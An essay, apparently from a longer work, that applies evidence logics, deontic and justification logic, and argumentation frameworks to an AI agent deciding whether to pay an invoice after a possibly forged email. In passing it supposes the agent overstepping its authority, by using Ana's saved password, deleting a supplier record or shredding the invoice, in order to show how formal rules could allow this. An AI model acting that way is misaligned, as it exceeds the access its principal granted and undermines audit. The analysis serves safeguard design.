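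But suppose the agent instead calls Acme on the number in the supplier record, and an employee confirms that the account hasn't changed. In practice, this should settle the matter. In the model, the employee's statement leaves open w3 and w4, the same set that the supplier record leaves open. The family already contains that set, and a set can't belong to a family twice, so the call has no effect and the agent still has no belief about the account.

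The agent could fix this by withdrawing the email after the call, but the logic doesn't require it to. It could also treat the call as hard information, in Baltag and colleagues' sense, and delete w1 and w2. That is risky because hard information is irrevocable and the employee might be dishonest.

### What a set of worlds leaves out

The phone call has no effect because a set doesn't record where it came from. All sets also have equal weight, so one forged email can offset any number of honest confirmations. The same feature gives some protection, since a thief achieves no more by sending ten identical emails than by sending one. Van Benthem and colleagues write that modelling sources and how much an agent trusts them is "quite feasible", but leave it for other work.

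Representing evidence as a set also assumes that the agent knows what its evidence implies. Bjorndahl and Özgün drop this assumption in *Uncertainty About Evidence* (2019). In their example, which comes from Timothy Williamson, you glance at a clock and see that the minute hand is on the right-hand side. If the hand is at 15 minutes past, then in one version of their model your glance narrows its position to between 7.5 and 22.5 minutes, which rules out 6. But if the hand were at 8 minutes, the same glance would narrow its position to between 4 and 19 minutes, which includes 6. You don't know how precise your glance is, so you can be sure only that the hand is between 0 and 30 minutes.

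The delivery note could be similarly ambiguous, since "38 chairs" may be the whole delivery or only what came on the first van. If the agent can't tell which, it doesn't know that any chairs are missing. Bjorndahl and Özgün assume that evidence is never false, though, so their model wouldn't work for a forged email.

All these models also assume logical omniscience, so they treat the agent as having compared every document it holds.

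### Ranking the evidence

*Evidence Logics with Relational Evidence* (Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman, 2017) deals directly with unequal reliability. Each piece of evidence orders the worlds from less to more plausible, rather than being a set that includes some worlds and excludes others. The pieces also have an order of priority. A rule merges them into one overall ordering, and the agent believes what is true in the most plausible worlds. Infinite cases where no world is most plausible need a more careful definition of belief.

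Under the lexicographic rule, world v is at least as plausible as world w overall if every piece of evidence either ranks v at least as high as w or is overruled by a higher-priority piece that ranks v strictly above w. In Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman's example, a patient with a cough consults an intern, a family doctor and an allergist, who rank four possible diseases differently. The patient concludes that they have an allergy if they trust the allergist most and the intern least, but not if they trust all three equally.

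For the invoice, the email ranks w1 and w2 above w3 and w4, the supplier record does the reverse, and the delivery note ranks w2 and w4 above w1 and w3. Suppose the delivery note has the same priority as the supplier record. The most plausible worlds then depend on where the email goes:

| Priority of the email | Most plausible worlds | What the agent believes about the account |
|---|---|---|
| Below the supplier record | w4 | Unchanged |
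| Equal to the supplier record | w2 and w4 | Nothing |
| Above the supplier record | w2 | Changed |

A better policy would rank the email and the supplier record equally and put a call to the recorded number above both. The agent would then begin with no belief about whether the account had changed, which is a reason to call, and the call would settle the question. If the policy instead ranked the email below the record because emails are easy to forge, the agent would believe that the account was unchanged and would have no reason to check. It would keep paying the old account after a supplier really had changed accounts.

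Priorities are still crude, because under the lexicographic rule no amount of lower-priority evidence can outweigh a higher-priority piece. Someone also has to choose the order, although a company can probably rank its types of document more easily than it can give each one a number. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) instead records which arguments attack which.

### Degrees of support

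Dempster–Shafer theory assigns a source's certainty, a number between 0 and 1, to the set of worlds that the source supports. It assigns the rest to the set of all worlds, because doubting a source isn't the same as having evidence for the opposite. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each number from one source by each number from the other. It assigns each product to the worlds that the two corresponding sets share, discards the product if they share none, and rescales the remaining products to add up to 1.

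Suppose the company gives the supplier record a certainty of 0.9 and the email 0.5. These figures are invented.

| Which sources to rely on | Product | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Impossible, so discard it |
| Supplier record only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Account unchanged |
| Email only | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Account changed |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | No conclusion |

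The last three products add up to 0.55. Dividing each by this sum gives a degree of belief of 0.82 that the account is unchanged and 0.09 that it has changed, with 0.09 left uncommitted. Unlike the sets, these numbers change when a phone call is added to the evidence. If the call also has a certainty of 0.9, belief that the account is unchanged rises to 0.98.

Unfortunately, repetition also raises these degrees of belief. The multiplication treats sources as independent, so if a thief sends ten emails and the agent gives each one a certainty of 0.5, their combined certainty is 0.999. Weighed against the supplier record alone, the emails produce a degree of belief of 0.99 that the account has changed. To avoid this, the agent would have to recognise that the emails share a source, which a thief would try to hide.

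Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when sources conflict. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The rule discards every combination in which the doctors disagree, so the result is certainty that the patient has a tumour.

Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, connect this theory to the topological one. They observe that how much evidence an agent should demand depends on what it's trying to avoid. Imagine two cars with the same sensors and the same readings:

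- The object ahead is moving (90% certain).
- It is a motorbike (75%).
- It is a pedestrian (45%).

A fully autonomous car should stop at the slightest evidence of danger, so it can treat every argument as a justification, even one that other evidence contradicts. If it combines readings by taking what they have in common, its degree of belief that there is a pedestrian is about 0.17. A driver-assist car shouldn't keep distracting its driver with false alarms, so it can require a dense argument, which no other evidence contradicts. The motorbike reading contradicts the pedestrian reading, so this car's degree of belief that there is a pedestrian is zero.

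Ana's company could use both standards. When deciding whether to hold a payment, the agent could count every argument, and a degree of belief of 0.09 that the account has changed may then be enough to hold it. When deciding whether an account is safe to pay, the agent could require an argument that nothing contradicts. Both accounts then get a degree of belief of zero, and the agent should ask. If the delivery note has a certainty of 0.8, the belief that chairs are missing stays at 0.8 under either standard, since nothing contradicts it. Using both standards matches our intuitions about the case better than any single threshold does.

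The mathematics doesn't determine whether 0.82 is enough for a €2,000 payment. If we read the figures as limits on a probability, the chance that the account is unchanged is between 82% and 91%. Paying €2,000 to the new account would then lose between about €1,640 and €1,820 on average, if a wrong payment is never recovered. Paying the recorded account is much safer, because if Acme has moved its account, the money will probably come back or reach Acme late. The same degree of belief might justify a €20 payment without further checks. Someone has to supply these costs and defend the original 0.9 and 0.5, and an auditor should be suspicious if the agent picked the numbers itself. Computation could also be a problem with hundreds of documents, though not with three. Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that calculating degrees of belief in their model is #P-complete, roughly as hard as counting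 all the solutions to a logical puzzle.

Gathering more evidence also takes resources. Majer and colleagues attach to each piece of evidence the resources sufficient to obtain it, such as time, money or a security clearance. Their logic can then express that evidence for a statement is available within a given budget. This could make precise the idea that the defeaters that matter are those the agent has or could readily find. Ana would still have to choose the budget herself. For a €2,000 invoice, she could set it at ten minutes, which would cover reading the inbox and calling Acme but not visiting the warehouse.

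### Sharing evidence between agents

A company may have one agent that reads email and another that handles deliveries. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) shows that if two such agents share everything, they can lose knowledge they both had.

In their example, Charles has murdered his wife, Daisy. Either killing her or intending to kill her would make him guilty of a crime. Alice, the jury foreperson, has true evidence that he intended to kill her and a false alibi from his friend. Bob, the detective, has a true statement from a drunk eyewitness to the killing and love letters that Charles forged to suggest that he did not intend to kill her. Alice knows that Charles is guilty because her evidence of intent is consistent with the alibi. Bob knows it too, because the eyewitness statement is consistent with the letters.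 But when they share their evidence, the alibi and the letters together suggest that Charles is innocent, and neither Alice nor Bob still believes that he is guilty.

Some logicians consider it a flaw if a group can fail to know something that one of its members knows, and they have proposed definitions that rule this out. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes reply that people can't tell which of their beliefs are knowledge, so they can't share only what they know. They can only share all their evidence, and more evidence can always defeat a belief. This seems right, and it means an auditor has to specify whose evidence counts. A payment could be justified on the payment agent's evidence but unjustified on the company's.

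The dense-open account doesn't depend on classical logic either. *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic* (Sedlár, 2026) extends it to intuitionistic logic, which is constructive, and the same formula still expresses justification. The paper also extends it to a relevant logic, where an agent with inconsistent beliefs doesn't have to believe everything, but this version needs an extra operator in the language. Neither version changes what Ana's agent believes about the invoice. The intuitionistic one might make it easier to combine evidence models with the constructive logics that some researchers use for access control.

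## From justified belief to what ought to be done

Ana's agent's beliefs alone don't give it a reason to pay, however carefully it weighs its documents. Reasoning from beliefs to actions requires a logic of obligation, called deontic logic.

### Pay it or shred it

In standard deontic logic, OF means "F is obligatory". In each model, some possible worlds are ideal, and OF is true if F holds in all of them. Every logical truth is therefore obligatory, and so is everything that follows from an obligation. Axiom D guarantees at least one ideal world, so a contradiction is never obligatory. Hardly anyone is satisfied with this system, as Svoboda notes in *Are Deontic Modals Hyperintensional?*, but it is the one people compare their own systems with.

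Let P be "the agent pays the invoice" and S be "the agent shreds the invoice". Then:

1. OP, from Ana's request
2. O(P → (P ∨ S)), because P → (P ∨ S) is a logical truth
3. O(P ∨ S), from lines 1 and 2

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. So if an agent ought to pay an invoice, it ought to pay it or shred it. Alf Ross published this paradox in 1941, using the example of an order to post a letter, which seems to imply an order to post it or burn it.

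Svoboda once asked a conference audience, mostly philosophers, whether "Mary, feed the sheep!" entails "Mary, feed the sheep or the goats!" Most thought it didn't, and Svoboda agrees, because only the second order lets Mary choose which animals to feed. The logician Marie Duží defended the inference, arguing that the second order merely requires less. She has a point, because the obligation to pay or shred, O(P ∨ S), doesn't cancel the obligation to pay, OP, and an agent that shreds the invoice has still failed to pay it. But a conclusion can be passed on without its premises. If Ana's agent hands the job to a second agent and tells it only to "pay it or shred it", the second agent can shred the invoice and report that it followed its instructions.

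### Obligatory because of what?

Standard deontic logic doesn't represent the reason for an obligation. *A hyperintensional logical framework for deontic reasons* (Faroldi and Protopopescu, 2019) does this with justification logic, reading t:F as "F is obligatory because of t". If r is Ana's request and P is paying, r:P means that paying is obligatory because she asked.

The payment term from justification logic, [r·((k·x)·y)]:p, doesn't survive this new reading. It came from applying r:(m → p) to a reason for m, "the invoice matches". If the colon means "obligatory because of", that step needs a reason why m is *obligatory*, and nobody has ordered the invoice to match. Ghari (2021), in *A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications*, avoids the problem by having separate kinds of justification for knowledge and for obligation. The agent can then reason as follows:

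1. The documents, (k·x)·y, are a reason to believe m.
2. m
3. m → r:P, which is Ana's conditional order
4. r:P, from lines 2 and 3

In Ghari's logic, line 2 follows from line 1 because reasons for knowledge are never false. A company that worries about forged invoices would instead adopt line 2 as a policy for particular kinds of document. Either way, the log records what convinced the agent that Ana's condition held and whose order made the payment obligatory. From here on, every term is a reason for an obligation.

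Faroldi and Protopopescu also argue that reasons are hyperintensional, so a reason for one statement needn't be a reason for a logically equivalent one. In an example of Faroldi's that Svoboda quotes, "you drive" is logically equivalent to "you drive, or you drive and drink". If the two were interchangeable after "ought", Faroldi argues, drinking and driving would be an acceptable way to meet an obligation to drive. Likewise, "pay the invoice" is equivalent to "pay the invoice, or pay it and delete the supplier record", but Ana gave no reason to consider deleting anything. In justification logic, r:P doesn't imply that r is a reason for the longer sentence.

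### Blocking Ross's inference

In justification logic, Ross's inference needs a reason for the logical law it uses:

1. r:P
2. a:(P → (P ∨ S)), where a is a constant
3. [a·r]:(P ∨ S), from lines 1 and 2 by application

You can use line 2 only if the constant specification, the list of laws that have reasons, includes it. A company can leave it out, and then line 3 doesn't follow. Faroldi and Protopopescu (2023), in *All-Things-Considered Ought via Reasons in Justification Logic*, think some laws belong on the list more than others. A reason to do A on condition that you do both A and B is trivial and fairly plausible, but a reason to do A or B on condition that you do A is less so.

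Removing a single law may not be enough, because other laws can combine to replace it. Suppose the list still includes these two:

- a₁:((¬P ∧ ¬S) → ¬P)
- a₂:(((¬P ∧ ¬S) → ¬P) → (P → ¬(¬P ∧ ¬S)))

Applying a₂ to a₁, and the result to r, gives [(a₂·a₁)·r]:¬(¬P ∧ ¬S). The agent must not leave the invoice both unpaid and unshredded, and it can comply by shredding it. It's safer to start with an empty list and check what each addition makes derivable.

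If the list is rich enough for Ross's inference to go through, the conclusion has the term a·r rather than r, and Ana's request alone still isn't a reason to pay or shred. The extra constant shows that somebody weakened her order, so the company could forbid agents from passing on any order with a term like this. Standard deontic logic uses the same O in OP and O(P ∨ S), so the notation doesn't show which order is Ana's.

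### Is the cure worse than the disease?

Svoboda objects that hyperintensional deontic logics avoid paradoxes by giving up inferences that everyone accepts. A logic that allowed no inferences would avoid every paradox, but it would be useless. One of the lost inferences is that if Jim ought to visit all his cousins and Tim is one of them, Jim ought to visit Tim. The same inference fails for belief, because Jim can believe that he has visited all his cousins without realising that Tim is one. Svoboda concludes that "ought" doesn't work like "believes".

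Svoboda also thinks that "or" causes the trouble, rather than equivalence in general. "You ought to drive and drive and drive" sounds odd but adds no new obligation. A driver who sings or drinks has still met an obligation to drive, though the one who drinks has broken another rule. This is a good reply. An agent that pays Acme and deletes the supplier record has done what Ana asked, but also something it had no authority to do.

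Svoboda's most technical criticism concerns a different system of Faroldi's, in which "Jim ought to buy oranges or tangerines" is equivalent to "Jim ought to buy oranges or Jim ought to buy tangerines". That system cannot describe someone who must buy one of the two but can choose which. The justification logic has no axiom that makes these sentences equivalent. Svoboda also objects that Faroldi switches between sentences that guide action and sentences that are true or false. This matters less for an audit, which requires a true statement of what the agent was obliged to do rather than a new order.

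Justification logic does lose everyday inferences. Suppose Ana tells her agent to pay every invoice that matches. If the record puts the condition inside the obligation, as r:(m → P), the agent can't use the fact that Acme's invoice matches, for the reason given above. If the record has m → r:P, the agent can. So somebody has to write each order in the right form and supply the laws it needs.

How much a failed inference matters depends on whether the order requires or forbids an action. An agent that fails to derive an obligation to pay will probably ask Ana an unnecessary question. Failing to derive a prohibition is more dangerous, because if company policy forbids payments to unverified accounts and the agent can't infer that it mustn't pay this one, it may pay. The logic should therefore have few laws for orders to act and many more for prohibitions, unless the system already forbids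 everything that nobody has authorised. *Explicit non-normal modal logic* (2021) offers a range of justification logics that respond to Faroldi's argument, so a company could choose something between all of standard deontic logic and almost nothing.

### When two people give opposite orders

Suppose the company's finance director tells the agent not to pay Acme today. Let g be this order, so that we have both r:P and g:¬P. In standard deontic logic the orders become OP and O¬P, and no ideal world can satisfy both, which contradicts axiom D.

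D can be written as ¬O⊥, meaning that a contradiction is never obligatory, or as ¬(OF ∧ O¬F), meaning that obligations never conflict. The two versions are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, argue that they express different ideas. An order to do the impossible arguably defeats itself. Conflicting orders are an ordinary misfortune, like having promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. In justification logic the two ideas become separate axioms:

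- No impossibility: ¬(t:⊥). Nothing is a reason for a contradiction.
- No conflict: ¬(t:F ∧ t:¬F). No single reason supports both F and its negation.

The sum operation makes the no-conflict axiom unsuitable for the company, even though Ana's request and the director's order are different reasons. By the sum axiom, r:P gives [r + g]:P and g:¬P gives [r + g]:¬P. The single reason r + g then supports both P and ¬P, which the no-conflict axiom rules out.

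The no-impossibility axiom excludes the pair of orders even without sums, because applying g to r gives [g·r]:⊥, just as the supplier record and the email combined into a reason for a contradiction. Faroldi and colleagues work out how the two axioms compare in general:

| Logic | Can r:P and g:¬P both hold? | Can t:⊥ hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No impossibility | No | No |
| No conflict, with sum, and every axiom has a constant | No | No |
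| No conflict, with sum, and an empty list of constants | No | Yes |
| No conflict, without sum | Yes | Yes |

The two axioms are equivalent when the logic has sums and every axiom has a constant. If t were a reason for a contradiction, the constants would turn t into one reason for P and another for ¬P. With sums, the no-conflict axiom rules out such a pair. Removing some of the constants breaks the equivalence, but only removing the sum operation lets the agent record both orders.

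Ghari also prefers to allow conflicts between different reasons. Faroldi and Protopopescu's 2019 system rules them out. On Ghari's reading, this implies that if the library's rules oblige you to return a book, you are also permitted to return it because you are hungry.

Dropping sums isn't quite enough, because the agent can still derive [g·r]:⊥, and a contradiction implies anything. If one constant a were a reason for both ⊥ → S and ⊥ → ¬S, then a·(g·r) would be a reason both to shred the invoice and not to shred it, and the no-conflict axiom would fail again. Each constant should therefore justify only one law.

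Even then, Ross's inference can do real damage once there are two orders. Let a be the constant for P → (P ∨ S) again, and let a′ be the constant for (P ∨ S) → (¬P → S):

1. [a·r]:(P ∨ S), from Ana's request
2. [a′·(a·r)]:(¬P → S), from line 1
3. [(a′·(a·r))·g]:S, from line 2 and the director's order

Ana wants the invoice paid, the director wants it left unpaid, and the agent now has a reason to shred it, although neither of them mentioned shredding. This example is a much stronger argument for restricting the constants than Ross's paradox alone.

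A logic is complete for a class of models if it can prove every formula that is valid in them. Until recently, logics with the no-impossibility axiom were complete for most kinds of model only if every axiom had a constant, so restricting the constants to block Ross's inference meant losing completeness. Faroldi and colleagues restore completeness for any list of constants. In their models, each reason picks out the worlds that are ideal according to that reason, and t:F is true if F holds in all of them. Some of these worlds are impossible ones where the laws of logic fail, so a reason can support one sentence but not an equivalent one. The earlier models required every reason to pick out at least one logically normal world. For the no-impossibility axiom, the new models require only that each reason pick out a world where ⊥ is false. For the no-conflict axiom, they require that it pick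 out a world where no sentence is true together with its negation.

Completeness assures an auditor that if it is impossible to prove that Ana's order makes shredding obligatory, there is a model where her order stands and shredding isn't obligatory. Faroldi and colleagues state the theorem for logics with sums, which Ana's company would want to drop, but Ghari proves completeness for a larger logic that includes a version without sums.

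### From several reasons to one "ought"

Recording both orders leaves open what the agent should do, because each is only a pro tanto reason and the other may outweigh it.

In an example from Faroldi and Protopopescu's 2023 paper, you have promised to meet a friend, but on the way you see a biker fall and get badly hurt, with nobody else around. You ought to stay, because the reason to help is more important than the promise. That might change if missing the meeting would lead to more people getting hurt, so Faroldi and Protopopescu compare whole sets of reasons. OF is true if the set of all reasons for F outranks the set of all reasons for ¬F. If the company decides that the director's order outranks Ana's request, the agent ought not to pay.

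Comparing sets lets us represent reasons that matter only in combination. A colleague's vague memory that Acme was changing banks and a small typing error on the invoice might each be no reason to hold a payment, but together they might be one. The usual sum can't express this if it supports only what one of its parts already supports, so Faroldi and Protopopescu suggest a separate operation whose results the modeller specifies directly.

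The comparison of sets of reasons is almost unrestricted. It can be circular or leave some sets unranked, and then there may be no overall "ought". Two sets can even outrank each other unless the company rules this out, in which case the agent both ought to pay and ought not to pay. The company also has a lot of ranking to do, since three reasons for paying and three against give seven non-empty sets on each side and 49 possible comparisons between them.

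Another problem is that a bad reason prevails if nothing counts against it. The email in Acme's name would then be enough to justify payment to the new account. Faroldi and Protopopescu suggest separating right reasons from wrong ones and ranking only the right ones. The access-control logics could separate them here, since neither Acme nor whoever sent the email has any authority over Ana's money.

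Giordani's *Reason-based Deontic Logic* instead describes two stages. The agent first selects its strong reasons, by whatever method of deliberation it uses, and then combines those that are compatible. An action is obligatory overall if every strong reason can be narrowed to a strong reason for that action. Topological evidence models apply the same test to belief, where a justification must be consistent with all the other evidence.

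In Giordani's example, Alice has promised to dine with Bob and to dine with Carl, but she would rather not see them together because Bob dislikes Carl. If neither promise is stronger, she ought to dine with at least one of them, but she is not obliged to choose either one in particular. If she is interested in Bob and selects her strong reasons accordingly, she ought to dine with him.

The method works well for the invoice. Leave the director out at first, and suppose there are three possibilities:

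- u1: the agent pays without asking.
- u2: it asks Ana and then pays.
- u3: it asks Ana and doesn't pay.

Ana's request supports {u1, u2}. The conflict over the account is a reason to ask first, which supports {u2, u3}. These overlap in u2, and every reason can be narrowed down to it, so the agent ought to ask and then pay. The two reasons only seemed to compete. (If Ana replies that the account is wrong, the possibilities change and the agent has to start again.)

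The director's order, added to these reasons, supports {u3} and is incompatible with Ana's request. If both count as strong, the agent has no overall obligation to pay or not to pay. But it still ought to ask, because both can be narrowed down to a reason that involves asking. Ana's request combined with the doubt about the account gives {u2}, and the director's order already gives {u3}. If the company instead counts only the director's order and the doubt about the account as strong, the agent ought to ask and ought not to pay.

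Overall obligations can conflict in Faroldi and Protopopescu's logic but never in Giordani's. Giordani's logic makes these obligations obey standard deontic logic, however, so Ross's inference is valid again at the final stage, and an agent that ought to pay ought to pay or shred. The agent still doesn't gain a reason to shred if the director forbids the payment, because Giordani separates reasons that can be combined from reasons that merely follow from others. The reason to "pay or shred" only follows from Ana's request, so the agent can't combine it with the director's order.

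Neither system fully records the decision. Both write the overall obligation as an O without a term, so an auditor can't tell from the formula which reason prevailed. Giordani acknowledges that the selection of strong reasons is hidden. Ana's company should log that selection separately, with the name of whoever made it.

### Logging in to the bank

To pay Acme, the agent has to log in to the bank, though Ana never mentioned logging in. In standard deontic logic, if paying is impossible without logging in, then every ideal world where the agent pays is one where it logs in, so logging in is obligatory. But the same argument makes every unavoidable side effect of paying obligatory, including reducing Ana's bank balance, which she didn't ask for as a goal.

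Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, try to capture what makes something a means. They use causal models, in which equations determine how some variables depend on others, and an intervention sets a variable by force to see what changes. "In order to achieve X, you ought to do Y" is true if:

1. X isn't already the case.
2. Doing Y brings X about.
3. No other intervention that brings X about has a better outcome.

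In their example, John can lose weight by exercising or by taking pills that have side effects. The modeller ranks avoiding side effects above losing weight. Both methods work, but exercise has the better outcome, so in order to lose weight John ought to exercise.

For the invoice, suppose payment goes through only if the agent logs in and submits a transfer. Logging in alone doesn't pay Acme, so "in order to pay, the agent ought to log in" fails condition 2. Logging in and submitting the transfer passes if no better option is available. The definition therefore supports the login only as part of a complete plan. To show that the login is necessary, an auditor would have to check separately that submitting a transfer without logging in fails. Yan and He's language can express this check. Condition 1 is also useful because it ends any obligation to pay, by any method, once Acme has its money.

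Condition 3 causes the trouble because Yan and He rank outcomes only by the facts that the modeller lists. Suppose the agent can pay today with Ana's saved password, or use its own login, which needs a code from Ana and would delay the payment until tomorrow. If the list mentions late payment but not the misuse of passwords, then in order to pay, the agent ought to use Ana's password. The problem of shredding the invoice also returns. If shredding isn't on the list, "log in, submit the transfer and shred the invoice" ranks exactly as high as the same plan without the shredding, so the agent ought to shred the invoice too.

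Listing password misuse as worse than a late payment rules out using Ana's password, but using the agent's own login still doesn't pass. This is because the possible interventions include setting "the invoice is paid" to true directly, with no login and no delay, and no real action is as good as that. The company would have to limit the comparison to actions the agent can actually take. Yan and He also define a weaker instrumental permission, but it is a poor safeguard against shortcuts because an action can have it even when there is a better way to reach the goal.

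An instrumental "ought" doesn't imply that the goal is right either. Yan and He borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Finlay: in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd. This can be true even if Max ought to turn himself in. Likewise, it may be true that in order to pay the thief, the agent ought to enter the new account number. A goal can warrant a means only if the goal is itself warranted, and Yan and He's logic has no rule for inferring that the means is warranted even then.

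The company needs to add such a rule and limit it. A sensible limit is the legal idea of implied authority, which covers acts that are necessary or incidental to Ana's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. This allows the agent to log in with its own credentials, but probably not to borrow Ana's password to save a day. Even if borrowing the password were allowed, the agent would still have to weigh the reasons against it.

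## Weighing reasons for and against an action

Ranking every set of reasons for an action against every set on the other side takes a lot of work, and the ranking doesn't show how one reason undoes another. Argumentation frameworks need only a list of the arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A procedure then finds the arguments that a careful person can accept together.

### Attack and defence

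*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments with an attack relation, which specifies which arguments attack which, regardless of what they are about. Dung's guiding idea is the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", meaning that an argument can survive an attack if another argument attacks the attacker.

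- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

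With finitely many arguments, anyone can find the grounded extension in three steps:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. These two arguments attack each other. Each argument forms a preferred extension on its own. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension.

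The grounded extension is the better standard for payments, because an agent that could choose between preferred extensions could always choose one that let it pay.

### Five arguments about one invoice

Ana's agent has these arguments:

- A: Pay €2,000 to the recorded account.
- B: Pay €2,000 to the new account.
- C: The email about the new account is unconfirmed.
- D: The delivery was short, so don't pay for 40 chairs.
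- E: Ana named the order, not the delivery, as the test.

A and B attack each other because the agent should pay only once. C attacks B. D attacks both A and B, and E attacks D.

Nothing attacks C or E, so the agent accepts them first. C attacks B, and E attacks D, so together they defend A against both its attackers. The agent accepts A in the next round and then stops, because nothing defends B or D. The grounded extension is {A, C, E}, and the agent should pay the recorded account.

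But Ana may have assumed that the chairs had arrived. If so, the short delivery is a reason to doubt that the order was her only test, and D also attacks E.

| Does D attack E? | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| No | {A, C, E} | {A, C, E} |
| Yes | {C} | {A, C, E} and {C, D} |

Whether the agent has a good enough case for paying €2,000 therefore depends on one attack. Dung's theory doesn't determine whether that attack belongs in the framework. That depends on what a reasonable agent would understand by Ana's words, given the facts about her and her company.

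Even the first version gives the wrong answer, because the agent ought to ask Ana before it pays anyone. The problem is a missing argument. An unconfirmed email is a weak reason to pay the new account, but it's also a reason to doubt the recorded one. We can add:

- H: Hold the payment and ask Ana, because the account is in doubt.

H attacks both A and B, and nothing attacks H. The grounded extension becomes {C, E, H}, so the agent asks. If Ana replies that the recorded account is correct, her reply attacks H, and A becomes acceptable again. The agent has gained and lost conclusions by adding arguments, which a monotonic logic doesn't allow.

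Using the framework, the agent can also explain to Ana that it is waiting because of the account, and that the missing chairs made no difference because her request didn't mention delivery. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) similarly uses argumentation to explain to agents why a norm does or doesn't apply to them.

These calculations are easy for six arguments, but some become hard for large frameworks. A computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, since every round except the last accepts at least one new argument. Deciding whether an argument belongs to *some* preferred extension is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one quickly. Deciding whether an argument belongs to *every* preferred extension is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the same class as deciding whether a formula is a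 theorem of the basic justification logics. Ease of computation is therefore another point in favour of the grounded extension.

### Looking inside the arguments

So far, we have drawn the attacks by hand. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken instead derive them from the arguments' contents. They developed this approach partly because Dung's theory is so abstract that, as they write elsewhere, it can't provide guidelines for choosing arguments and attacks.

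ASPIC+ has two kinds of rule. The premises of a *strict* rule guarantee its conclusion, while those of a *defeasible* rule only create a presumption in its favour. There are also two kinds of premise: *axioms*, which nobody can attack, and *ordinary premises*, which are uncertain. An argument is a tree of rules that starts from premises. The case for A might be:

1. The supplier record lists a certain account. (Ordinary premise)
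2. Acme banks at that account. (From 1, because supplier records are usually right)
3. The invoice matches the order. (Ordinary premise)
4. Pay €2,000 to that account. (From 2 and 3, because of Ana's request)

Lines 2 and 4 use defeasible rules. Critics can rebut or undercut this argument, and they can also undermine it:

- *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. For example, the agent may have misread the supplier record.
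- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step. The email does this to line 2.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step itself. If nobody has updated the supplier records for five years, the rule that they are usually right no longer applies.

A critic cannot directly attack a strict step or its conclusion. If a valid deduction has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, so the critic has to challenge something earlier in the argument.

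Some logicians would drop defeasible rules and add premises such as "this supplier record is normal", so that every attack targets a premise. Modgil and Prakken reply that people do jump to conclusions and then argue about them, and that the purely deductive version may give counterintuitive results. Defeasible rules also let an auditor see whether the agent had bad information or relied on a bad rule.

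An undercutting attack always succeeds, but a rebutting or undermining attack fails if it is weaker than the part of the argument it attacks. The email conflicts only with line 2, so the agent should compare it with the supplier record, not with the whole case for payment. Otherwise, the authority of Ana's request might make up for an unreliable record. Once the agent knows which attacks succeed, it can use Dung's procedure to find the grounded extension.

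### Checking that the rules behave

Caminada and Amgoud proposed *rationality postulates* for systems of this kind. Under these postulates, the conclusions an agent accepts together should be consistent. They should stay consistent after the agent adds everything that follows from them by strict rules, and they should already include those consequences.

It's easy to write rules that cause trouble. Suppose the company has these:

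- If the invoice matches, pay in full. (Defeasible)
- If the delivery is short, pay only for what arrived. (Defeasible)
- Anyone who pays in full doesn't pay only for what arrived. (Strict)

The third rule extends the case for full payment to the conclusion "don't pay only for what arrived", which rebuts the case for part payment. The case for part payment can't attack that conclusion in return, because it comes from a strict rule. Full payment therefore wins, even though the third rule was only meant to prevent the agent from doing both.

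The solution is to add the same rule in reverse, so that anyone who pays only for what arrived doesn't pay in full. Each case then attacks the other. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, recommends doing this for every strict rule because it fits the meaning of a strict rule and helps to satisfy the postulates. The company still has to choose between full and part payment, but the wording of its rules no longer determines the choice.

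### How strong is a chain of reasons?

Someone also has to decide which arguments are stronger. Companies can rank their rules, but most arguments use several rules, and Prakken shows that two sensible ways of comparing such arguments can give opposite results.

In Prakken's example, a professor snores in the library. There are three defeasible rules:

- People who snore are misbehaving. (Weakest)
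- Professors may use the library. (Stronger)
- People who misbehave may not use the library. (Strongest)

The *last-link* principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the professor has to leave. The *weakest-link* principle considers every uncertain part of each argument. If the snoring is also less certain than the professorship, the professor can stay.

Some people think the last-link principle is right here because the real conflict is between two rules about who may use the library. But suppose someone was born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are usually Scottish, Scottish people usually like whisky, and fitness lovers usually don't. With the same ranking, the last-link principle implies that this person likes whisky, while the weakest-link principle implies that they don't. The second result seems more reasonable, because doubt about whether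 the person is Scottish should carry through to the conclusion that they like whisky.

Decisions about payments depend on both factual generalisations and rules about what to do. Suppose the agent makes a weak inference from the email that Acme has a new account, then applies a strong rule that it should always pay suppliers at their current account. The company also has a rule of medium strength against paying unconfirmed accounts. The last-link principle compares only the two rules about payment, so the agent pays the thief unless another argument attacks the claim that the account has changed. Under the weakest-link principle, the agent does not pay, assuming that the email is also the less reliable premise.

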